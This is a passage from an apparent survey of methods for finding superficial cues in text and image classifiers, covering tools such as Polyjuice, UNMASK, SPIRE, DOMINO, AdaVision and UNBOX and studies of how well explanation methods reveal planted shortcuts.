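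RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, got about 73% of the 300 edited pairs right, so it was clearly using the premise. It got only 42% right when the correct answer changed from neutral to entailment. Its accuracy on the normal test set was 91%. The gap between 91% and 73% could mean that it relied partly on the hypothesis, though the edited pairs may also have been harder.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automates this check. The test takes each pair the model labels entailment or contradiction and replaces its premise with one from another random pair. The two sentences are now almost certainly unrelated, so the label should change to neutral. The model's score is the share of predictions that change. The test needs only predicted labels and a dataset to draw premises from.

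Models trained on MNLI changed their answer only 47% to 82% of the time, while models trained on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, did so at least 97% of the time. A model trained on only part of each SQuAD2.0 example also scored very well, so both datasets contain strong cues, but only the MNLI models relied on them.

The swap test does not catch a model that relies on word overlap, because two random sentences share few words. It is also unreliable on SNLI, where so many sentences describe a man or a woman doing something that random pairs often seem to be about the same person. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped SNLI pairs, "neutral" was the correct label for only 70%.

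### Why "not" is harder to test than a name

Joshi and colleagues distinguish cues by how changing them affects the correct label. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a cue changes the correct label. The probability of sufficiency for a given label is the chance that adding the cue to an example with a different label changes the correct label to the given one. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" scores high on necessity because replacing it often changes the correct label, and low on sufficiency because it never determines the label alone.

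A tester can check for reliance on the name "Spielberg" by replacing it with another director's name. Any large change in the prediction is a fault. Undue reliance on "not" is harder to test for, because deleting the word usually changes the right answer, so a good classifier should change its prediction too. The tester has to remove "not" and express the same meaning in another way, which requires rewriting more of the sentence, and this rewriting may also affect the prediction.

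### Polyjuice

*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) let analysts test a suspected cause of errors by rewriting inputs automatically. A later tool from the same group, *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of similar sentences to write controlled edits. The user supplies a sentence and can add a code for the type of change, such as negation, insertion or a different quantity, and mark blanks where the change should go. From "It is great for kids", the negation code might give "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". A filter then discards edits that are much less probable than the original sentence.

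Polyjuice's edits can change the correct label, so people have to label the results. Labeling took about 36 seconds per usable pair in the inference task, while crowd workers in an earlier study took about two minutes to write such an edit by hand.

Wu and colleagues used the tool to examine the negation cue in a RoBERTa model. Given the premise "A woman is holding a baby by a window", the model correctly labelled "This woman is looking out the window" as neutral. It switched to contradiction for "This woman isn't looking out the window" but not for "This woman is not looking out the window". To see whether this was a general pattern, they generated negated versions of 895 hypotheses that the model had correctly labelled neutral. Adding "not" and adding "n't" each changed the label to contradiction about 43% of the time. Replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so 92.8% of the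 time.

The odd result for "isn't" was therefore specific to one sentence, while the effect of "no" was widespread. However, 92.8% is not an error rate, because some of the edited hypotheses do contradict their premises and nobody labelled them all.

Edits can also correct a misleading feature attribution. Another model judged "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" to be duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" in the second question a low weight, yet changing it to "woman" flipped the prediction. Wu and colleagues showed 13 graduate students SHAP explanations and let them try their own edits. The students mostly edited the words with the highest weights. They then predicted the model's answers to Polyjuice edits selected to conflict with the SHAP weights, and were wrong 45% of the time, almost as often as if they had guessed.

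### UNMASK: from 625 guesses to ten patterns

Polyjuice still relies on a person to suspect the cue, but UNMASK automates that step as well as the test. Ravuru and Srivastava drew 5,000 MNLI training examples, balanced across the three labels, and gave them to GPT-4o in batches of 40 without the labels. For each batch, GPT-4o proposed up to five surface patterns, each with a one-line Python expression that tests whether a pair of sentences has the pattern, so a program can check the whole dataset. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each of the 625 resulting expressions matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After the program removed duplicates and expressions that still failed, 172 patterns remained.

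One of them is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "not", "never" or "didn't". The published rates imply roughly these counts in a held-out part of the data:

| | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Negation in the hypothesis | 158 | 139 |
| No negation | 342 | 861 |

The odds of contradiction are 158 to 139 with a negation and 342 to 861 without one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.86. (The paper's introduction gives this figure for "never", but its detailed results give it for the whole list.)

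Fisher's exact test calculates how often a table at least this uneven would arise if the pattern had nothing to do with the label, keeping the row and column totals fixed. With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 such tests, and about 26 would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if no pattern predicted anything. UNMASK therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

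p₍k₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / 516

It accepts the k smallest. The aim is to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results to about 5%.

A pattern had to pass twice, first on 70% of the examples and then on the remaining 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 each time. The program then grouped patterns that tend to occur together, took one from each group, and kept the ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision. None of the steps so far use the classifier, so the ten patterns describe only the data.

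### Removing the cue and measuring the change

UNMASK first runs a quick screen on examples where the cue and the correct label disagree, such as hypotheses that contain a negation but don't contradict the premise. If the classifier predicts contradiction more often for these than for examples without the cue, UNMASK keeps the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. Passing only suggests that the classifier uses the cue, because something else that tends to accompany negation could be misleading it.

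The decisive test uses edited versions of real examples. GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and is instructed not to swap in a synonym. The Python expression confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without seeing the intended label, and if the two labels differ, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

In one example, the premise is that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis was that "neither" kind may do so "because no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis is that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The edit removes all the listed words, but the hypothesis still contradicts the premise.

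For each edited pair, the effect is the score after the edit minus the score before:

Δp = p(y | edited pair) − p(y | original pair)

Here y is the label that the cue predicts. If BERT gave contradiction a probability of 0.90 before the edit and 0.78 after it, Δp would be −0.12. UNMASK confirms a cue if the average Δp is below −0.03 and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01.

The table shows the results for MNLI. The changes are for BERT, averaged over three training runs.

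| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Average change (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
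| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
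| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The odds ratio was a poor guide to reliance. The three overlap patterns had some of the lowest odds ratios and the largest effects, while the pattern with the highest odds ratio was the only one that UNMASK confirmed on neither model. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses this pattern, but the evidence is thin, and it is safer to say that its use was not confirmed. The published rates imply that the pattern applied to only about six of the 1,500 held-out examples, five of them contradictions. The test used only 27 edited pairs, and the average change on BERT was larger than for two patterns that passed. The researchers estimate that a test this small had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

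The nine confirmations on BERT also amount to fewer than nine separate discoveries, because many of the patterns are similar. Three of the ten patterns are versions of word overlap, six involve negative or absolute words, and one is about length. Earlier work had already documented all three kinds of cue, and GPT-4o's training data may well have included descriptions of them. The result shows that the pipeline can recover known cues, which the researchers chose these models to test, but it is weaker evidence that the pipeline would find unknown ones.

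### Sentiment and toxicity

UNMASK found ten patterns in each of two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. Nearly all were lists of words such as "superb" or "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Only five patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDB occurred often enough to test on BERT. None passed the test, and the average changes were −0.3 points for SST-2 and −0.7 points for IMDB.

The classifier may still use sentiment words despite this result. An edit that removes "superb" but keeps the review positive must express the praise another way, and BERT evidently recognised the new wording. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, and that the test can reject patterns with strong correlations. The researchers ran the test on only one model, with one training run per dataset.

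For toxic comments, by contrast, UNMASK confirmed all ten patterns on both models, with changes of 24 to 67 points. Several patterns were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which a toxicity classifier should not treat as toxic in themselves. The largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide whether a confirmed cue is superficial.

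### What else an edit changes

The method assumes that an edit leaves the correct label unchanged. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that this held for 94 (49 of 50 for toxic comments and 45 of 50 for inference). The inference failures were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely", and all 50 inference edits passed on a lenient reading.

Even so, a 10% failure rate could matter. If one edit in ten changed the right answer, a perfect classifier might lower its score from 1 to 0 on those pairs, an average change of −10 points, without relying on the cue. Most of the contradiction patterns had smaller effects than that. But RoBERTa's results on the same edited pairs as BERT count against this explanation. For the pattern with "there" and "no", its scores hardly changed, and they should have changed if the edits had often altered the right answer.

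Editing a text to change a suspected cue can also change its tone, grammar and length. *RATE* (2024) addresses this problem for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It rewrites a text to remove an attribute, then rewrites the result to put the attribute back. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than comparing one with the original, helps cancel out the side effects of rewriting.

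UNMASK can also overstate a cue's effect, because it normally removes several cues in one edit and credits the whole change to each of them. In the toy classifier of atheist and Christian posts, for example, a post with "Posting", "Host" and "God" gets a score of 0.9, and removing all three words lowers it to 0.2. Each word would get a Δp of −0.7, although removing "Host" alone changes the score by only −0.2 and removing "God" alone changes nothing. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the measured effect as an upper bound on a cue's own contribution. For toxic comments, they also tried removing one cue at a time, and nine of the ten patterns, all except interjections, still passed on BERT.

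The measured effect can also be too small. In the temple example, the edit replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The edit passed the check because "cannot" is not on the list of negation words, but a classifier that responds to negation in general would still respond to it. The test removes only the cue that the expression matches, and the classifier may have learned a broader one.

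Some cues can't be written as an expression. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic and style as examples, so UNMASK would probably find the agency's name in the Reuters articles but miss its house style.

### Preference data without a model

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first half of the pipeline on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models made up of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, answers of more than 300 words had 6.39 times the odds of being rejected. The phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" predicted the preferred answer in the maths part (odds ratio 22.7), as did refusing a request for personal information in the safety part (odds ratio 161). None of the 95 candidates passed in the part on following precise instructions.

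The researchers tested no reward model here, so these patterns describe the collection and don't show that any reward model favours the phrase or penalises length. Some of the patterns may not be superficial, since refusing to reveal personal information is often the right answer. Others look like accidents, such as the names of the houses at Harry Potter's school, which predicted the preferred answer in another part of the collection.

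### What each stage needs

UNMASK needs labelled data for its statistical filter, and it needs the classifier's weights only to repair the classifier. A tester without the original training data could run the filter on similar labelled examples, but it would then find the cues in those examples and might miss cues that appear only in the training set.

For toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared repairs based on all ten patterns with repairs based on the nine that had passed the stricter test. Accuracy on the group of comments BERT classified least accurately rose from 59.0% to 70.7% with all ten and to 71.8% with the nine. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs, so confirming the cues first made little difference there.

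A tester who already suspects a cue can skip the search and start with the edits. The tests on MNLI used between 27 and 421 distinct examples per pattern, so they needed few queries to the classifier. Writing the edits accounted for $6.89 of the $9.54 in language-model fees for a full run.

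## Finding superficial cues in image classifiers

Text is made of words, so UNMASK could check thousands of sentence pairs for a pattern with one line of code. A photograph is a grid of pixels, and a similar line of code can't check whether it shows a person or a kitchen. Cutting the photograph into patches doesn't help much, because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next. To compare photographs with and without a cue, a tester needs either people to label the cue or another model to recognise it.

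Some visual cues aren't tied to a specific part of the image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that attribution maps can miss a classifier's reliance on colour, size or position, and that they can't highlight something missing from the picture.

### Covered patches

Removing part of a photograph, unlike removing a word from a text, requires filling the gap with something else. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the altered images. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". When a quarter of the image was covered, the predictions had little to do with what was still visible.

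Grey patches also distort a classifier's predictions. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) found that, among 100,000 copies of 200 photographs in which LIME had greyed out regions, the classifier labelled a disproportionate number "jigsaw puzzle" or "maze". When a generative model filled the regions with plausible scenery instead, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

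LIME covers patches of an image with a fill colour, and the choice of colour can make its explanations unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, and the patches it ranked highest overlapped between colours little more than random patches would. Covering those patches changed the predicted label no faster than covering random ones. *LIMEtree* (2020) found that the fill colour altered LIME's explanation of a husky photograph, and questions the role of snow in the original husky case. But Ribeiro and colleagues had trained their classifier on photographs chosen to make it rely on snow, so LIME's explanation isn't the only evidence that it did.

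Vision transformers process an image as separate patches and can simply leave some out. This avoids most of the problem, but it requires a change inside the network. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the outputs instead. One of their classifiers found a tumour in a brain scan but answered "healthy" when they covered irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Their correction is

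corrected scores = Wz + b

where z is the list of raw class scores for a covered image. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction matches the prediction for the uncovered image as often as possible. With two classes, this takes only six numbers.

After the correction, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches of brain scans more accurately. But the method may hide some real effects, because the fit treats every changed label as an error, even if the covered patches contained the tumour.

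### SPIRE: removing whole objects

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, cover a whole object instead of an arbitrary patch, and combine the results from many photographs. Their method, SPIRE, uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. For a target object M and another object S, it measures

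P(f(x without S) ≠ f(x)), with x drawn from photographs that contain both M and S

where f(x) is the classifier's yes-or-no answer to whether M is present. To remove S, the program puts a grey rectangle over it, leaving M uncovered. The measure needs only labels from the classifier.

Plumb and colleagues tested a classifier that detects tennis rackets. When they covered the people in photographs that also contained a racket, its prediction changed 63% of the time. In unedited photographs, the classifier found 86.6% of the rackets when a person was present but only 41.2% when nobody was. In one photograph, it missed the racket when the researchers removed the person, and reported a racket when they removed the racket and left the person, although a gradient map of the same photograph suggested that the person didn't matter.

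They tested about 2,700 pairs of objects that appeared together in at least 25 training photographs. In 29 pairs, removing the second object changed the classifier's answer at least 40% of the time. For four of these pairs, the table shows how often the second object appears in the collection.

| Target object | Other object | Share of all photographs with the other object | Share of photographs of the target with the other object |
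|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | Dining table | 10% | 76% |
| Tennis racket | Person | 54% | 99% |
| Toothbrush | Person | 54% | 54% |
| Tie | Cat | 4% | 1% |

People are no more common in photographs of toothbrushes than in other photographs, so counting objects in the training data would not have revealed that the classifier links the two. Ties and cats rarely appear together, and the classifier had apparently learned to treat a cat as evidence against a tie. A strong correlation also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will rely on it. When the researchers built training sets with strong correlations for 13 pairs of objects, the classifiers hardly relied on the second object for five of the pairs.

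The grey rectangles could have changed some answers by themselves, but across all the pairs, covering an object changed the answer in a median of 7.7% of photographs, far below the 40% threshold. This median may understate the effect of covering people, who often fill more of a picture than other objects do. The accuracy gaps in unedited photographs are better evidence, and for the 29 pairs they were generally in the expected direction.

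SPIRE can also repair a classifier by adding edited photographs to its training data until the two objects are no longer correlated. Suppose 200 training photographs consist of 90 with both a racket and a person, 90 with neither, and 10 with each object alone. SPIRE makes 80 more of each single-object type, half by covering an object with a grey rectangle and half by pasting one in, so that all four groups have 90. If it only covered people, every grey rectangle would appear beside a racket, and the rectangle would become a new superficial cue.

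The repair worked best on a classifier that distinguished runways from streets. Before the repair, covering the airplanes changed its prediction for 50.7% of runway photographs. Plumb and colleagues measured average precision, which combines misses and false alarms over all thresholds (100 is perfect). The repair raised it from 48.9 to 83.2 on data in which airplanes no longer helped to identify runways, but lowered it from 95.0 to 92.8 on the original data. Repairing all 29 COCO pairs together produced a much smaller gain, from 46.2 to 47.3.

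SPIRE can only test objects that somebody has outlined. For photographs of skin lesions with coloured stickers, the researchers avoided most of the outlining by grouping patches by colour and having a person mark which groups were stickers, but they already knew that the stickers were a cue.

### Slice discovery

Without labelled objects, a tester can start from the classifier's errors. A slice is a subset of inputs that share a describable property, and slice discovery algorithms search for slices with unusually many errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) states the condition as

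average loss in the slice > average loss overall + ε

where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is and ε is the smallest difference that matters. The search uses held-out data because deep networks often make almost no errors on their training examples.

DOMINO, a well-known algorithm of this kind, uses CLIP to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs get similar lists, and then looks for clusters of similar photographs that the classifier often mislabels. Unlike SpRAy, which clusters maps of what the network relied on, DOMINO needs only the photographs, their correct labels and the classifier's predictions.

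The result is a set of photographs, and someone still has to work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can do this correctly. They gave 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs from COCO, along with whether a network had correctly detected an object in each one. Some groups came from DOMINO, some from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of errors. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph they thought the network did badly on.

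The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 51% of those tested were correct.

| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that matched the description (out of 20) |
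|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| DOMINO | 73% | 12.9 |

Only DOMINO's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The two algorithms produced equally coherent groups, but coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the description, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms.

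Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out only the errors within a group. Suppose a network detects 80% of trains, whether or not there is snow. Among 200 photographs of trains in snow, it misses 40, and an algorithm that searches for errors might return 20 of those. All 20 would show a missed train in snow, although snow has no effect on the network's detection rate.

The students also disagreed with one another. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups that came from an algorithm. They agreed, for example, that the network had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

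Later work puts more emphasis on checking the hypotheses. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and presents a separate tool that gathers all the examples matching a description, including those the model gets right. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) applies slice discovery to models that locate objects in pictures and builds statistical checks into the search.

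Researchers still have no standard way to evaluate these methods. *HiBug2* (2025) attributes this partly to the lack of a single correct answer, since people label the same group differently. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures how purely each discovered group matches a slice the researchers already know. This measure helps compare algorithms, but it doesn't show whether a person would describe the slice correctly.

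### AdaVision: searching for failures with a person in charge

Several of the students wanted to see more photographs so that they could check their descriptions. AdaVision, which Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, makes this possible by adapting AdaTest's loop to images:

1. The user types a description, such as "stop sign". The program finds the closest matches in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned pictures.
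2. The program submits the pictures to the model under test, and the user marks some of the results as passes, failures or off-topic.
3. The program searches for more pictures that resemble both the description and up to three of the marked pictures, preferably failures.
4. A small model learns from the user's marks and moves likely failures to the top.
5. GPT-3 suggests new descriptions based on those with the most failures so far.

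The third step works because CLIP represents pictures and descriptions as directions in the same space. The new search uses the direction

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) · q_picture + sin(λα) · q_text] / sin α

where α is the angle between the two directions and λ is a random number from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the program searches by the description alone, and at λ = 0 by the pictures alone. If the failures so far show stop signs covered in snow, values in between will tend to find more of them.

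Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken a graduate course in a relevant field. The participants tested an ImageNet classifier called ViT-H/14, Google's commercial object detector and a model that writes captions. Each person spent one round of 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and another with a plain search tool that didn't adapt to the failures. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision, and 12 of the 40 found at least two distinct bugs with it, compared with one person who did so with the plain tool. Both tools let people search the same collection and see the model's predictions, so the comparison shows the value of adapting the search.

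Some of the bugs involved superficial cues. For example, ViT-H/14 labelled images of kitchen countertops "microwave" and images of witch hats "cauldron" when they contained no microwave or cauldron. Other bugs were hard cases, such as stop signs partly covered by snow, which Google's detector missed.

The researchers also compared AdaVision with DOMINO on six ImageNet classes. Each method supplied 30 descriptions, and two programs wrote captions for DOMINO's clusters. The researchers then collected 50 new pictures for each description and measured how often the classifier missed the object.

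| Source of the descriptions | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a" plus the class name | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| DOMINO, first caption program | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| DOMINO, second caption program | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These averages leave out the 62% and 33% of DOMINO's captions that were nonsensical or didn't mention the right object, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". Others made sense but did not describe a real weakness. For example, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new pictures of a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom.

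The comparison favoured AdaVision in one respect, because its users had searched the same collection that supplied the new pictures, while DOMINO had only ImageNet's validation photographs. ViT-H/14 makes few errors on those photographs, so DOMINO had few to cluster. DOMINO did better in the study by Johnson and colleagues, probably because the network there made more errors and people wrote the descriptions.

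Gao and colleagues also used the failures to improve ViT-H/14, retraining it on 20 pictures for each of the 30 descriptions. Its accuracy on new pictures matching those descriptions rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Training on the same number of ordinary pictures of the six classes raised accuracy on the difficult pictures only to 82.5%. Retraining on the failures also raised accuracy on pictures from Google Images, from 76.7% to 90.6%.

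AdaVision needs a suitable image collection to search. LAION-5B covers everyday scenes well, but it may have too few medical or satellite images, and CLIP is probably worse at recognising them.

### UNBOX: rewriting a prompt until the score rises

UNBOX doesn't need a collection of pictures, because an image generator draws them. At each step, the generator draws the current prompt and the classifier returns s, its score for the class under study. The program then calculates

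trend = s − (running average of earlier scores)

distance = max(0, 0.01 − s)

It turns these numbers into a short written instruction. If the running average is 0.0004 and the new score is 0.0007, the trend is 0.0003, which counts as an improvement because it exceeds the tolerance of 0.0001. The score is still very low, so the instruction is to make a large change of subject or setting. One language model uses the instruction to suggest an edit, and another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words.

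Many prompts raise the score only briefly, so the program also stores the best ones. It splits these prompts into words, generates an image from each word separately, and describes the class with the five words whose images score highest. For "dog sled", these might include "husky" and "snow" as well as "sled".

A full 1,000-step search takes a little over four hours per class. Carnemolla and colleagues tested the method on 30 ImageNet classes and measured how similar each description was in meaning to the true class name.

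| Method | Access | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | Internals and images | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| WWW | Internals and images | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DEXTER | Internals | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| UNBOX | Scores only | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Random words | None | 0.03 | 0.03 |

UNBOX had the highest score on the transformer. Its scores on ResNet-50 varied by about 0.09 between runs, so its small lead over WWW there means little. UNBOX did less well when the descriptions were compared with real photographs of each class, scoring 0.43 on the transformer to WWW's 0.63, although WWW had used the same photographs to produce its descriptions.

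A description's similarity to the class name is a poor measure of how well a method finds superficial cues. UNBOX found that ResNet-50 often responded to water, waves and sea animals for the class "snorkel", whether or not a snorkel was visible. If the network relies on water, an accurate description should mention it, which would lower the similarity score. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge this. They list human validation among their contributions but report no results from it.

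They also tested UNBOX on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Starting from "a picture of a bird", the method produced "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. They then used CLIP to find training images that broke this pattern, and retrained a classifier to do well on every combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst combination was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% after similar retraining with the true background labels.

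Only the search for the two words was black-box, because the repair used the training photographs and trained a new classifier. The 88.6% also depends on the retraining method and on how well CLIP recognises backgrounds, so it is only indirect evidence that UNBOX described the cue well. Other methods had already found this cue. The search also started from the knowledge that the classifier dealt with birds.

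LIME and KernelSHAP can work in this setting because both fit their surrogate models to class probabilities. Carnemolla and colleagues incorrectly say that LIME and SHAP need more than these probabilities. UNBOX's advantage is that it needs no photograph to start from and describes a whole class rather than one prediction.

UNBOX has trouble with cues that are hard to put into words. It failed on "howler monkey", where the classifier seems to respond to the texture of dense leaves. Small changes to the prompt hardly affected the score, so the search had little to guide it.

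### Separating the classifier's habits from the generator's

The image generator has learned its own associations. If a tester asks it for a snorkel, it will probably draw the sea as well, and a high score could come from either. The generator may add water even when the prompt is only the word "snorkel". A description from UNBOX can therefore contain cues that come from the generator and not from the classifier, and the UNBOX experiments did not test for this. A tester could check by generating snorkels on a table and seas without snorkels, and comparing the scores.

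*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) automates a check of this kind. A language model proposes a cue and tests it by generating and editing pictures. When it reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the language model writes prompts for pictures that all contain the target object, some with the cue and some without. If the classifier's average scores for the two sets are too close, the search starts another round. Most searches took two to four rounds.

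The method uses only the model's scores. It found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

Li and colleagues also built 130 classifiers with known cues by lowering an object's score whenever a chosen cue was absent. For the stronger cues, a language model judge chose their method's descriptions over those of three simpler methods 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The descriptions were less accurate for unusual cues, such as an apron detector that responded only to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the language model that searched for cues was probably limited by its expectations about the world.

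Another test used ten more classifiers that each relied on two cues. When a high score required both cues, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach, the method found both in four of five classifiers. When either cue was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped searching after finding the first.

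## How reliably explanations reveal an unknown cue

Li and colleagues could check their method's answers because they had built the cues into the classifiers. Nobody knows which cues an ordinary classifier relies on, and explanation methods often disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) explained one prediction of a sentiment classifier in four ways. A gradient method ranked "eastwood" the most important word in the sentence, while LIME ranked it the least important. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names would not know which explanation to believe.

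### Planting a cue

Researchers get round this by testing explanation methods on classifiers with a planted cue:

1. They add a cue to the training data so that it predicts the label, for example by pasting a tag onto every X-ray of one class.
2. They train a classifier and confirm that it relies on the cue.
3. They explain its predictions and check whether the explanations, or people who read them, identify the cue.

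Sarpong and Commey point out that this design provides a known right answer about what the model uses, unlike comparing explanations with people's own reasons for a label.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on images that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of backgrounds correctly with the animals removed, so they scored explanations by how well they highlighted the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it also did well when it saw only the animals. An explanation that highlighted the dog might therefore have been correct despite scoring poorly.

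Zhou and colleagues, who include Ribeiro, solved this problem by randomly relabeling photographs of bird species that networks often confuse. They gave each photograph one of two labels, then altered the photographs of one class only, for instance by adding a watermark. Without the watermark, no network could be expected to get more than half the labels right, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using it.

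*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) planted features in tables, images and texts and tested several methods, including LIME and SHAP. In one experiment, all the methods gave the planted feature more weight when it was correlated with the label. The paper treats this as a weakness of the explanations, but a higher weight would be correct if the model had started to rely on the feature.

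### Tags, stripes and blur

In most of these tests, the researchers know what the explanation should show. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know this. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

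One study used three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, the researchers planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the cue's class. They then measured how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a network reliant if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. The results therefore describe very strong reliance, and weaker reliance would probably be harder to detect.

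The researchers then compared gradient maps using a measure of visual similarity, where 1 means the maps are identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ranges in the table cover four gradient-based methods and all three tasks.

| What the measure compares | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| **Known cue:** a reliant network's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that highlights only the cue | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
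| **Unknown cue:** maps of an image without the cue, from a reliant and a sound network | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| **False alarm:** maps of an image with the cue, from a sound and a reliant network | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

A good method would score high on the first row and low on the other two. The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image but mostly failed to highlight the blur.

The second row represents the engineer's situation, since someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Guided backpropagation produced fairly similar maps for the two networks on the tag task (0.64 to 0.75), which would give the engineer little reason for concern. The other three methods produced less similar maps (0.32 to 0.42), but two sound networks trained separately might also produce different maps, and a difference is useful only if someone can recognise it as a sign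 of trouble. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably revealed an unknown cue.

Concept activation vectors detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but were poor at detecting the blur even when it was tested for. Scores for other concepts, such as parts of the hand, did not differ detectably between networks that relied on the cue and those that did not, so they gave no hint of the hidden cue. Influence functions pointed to training images with the cue, but only when the researchers started from a test image that had it.

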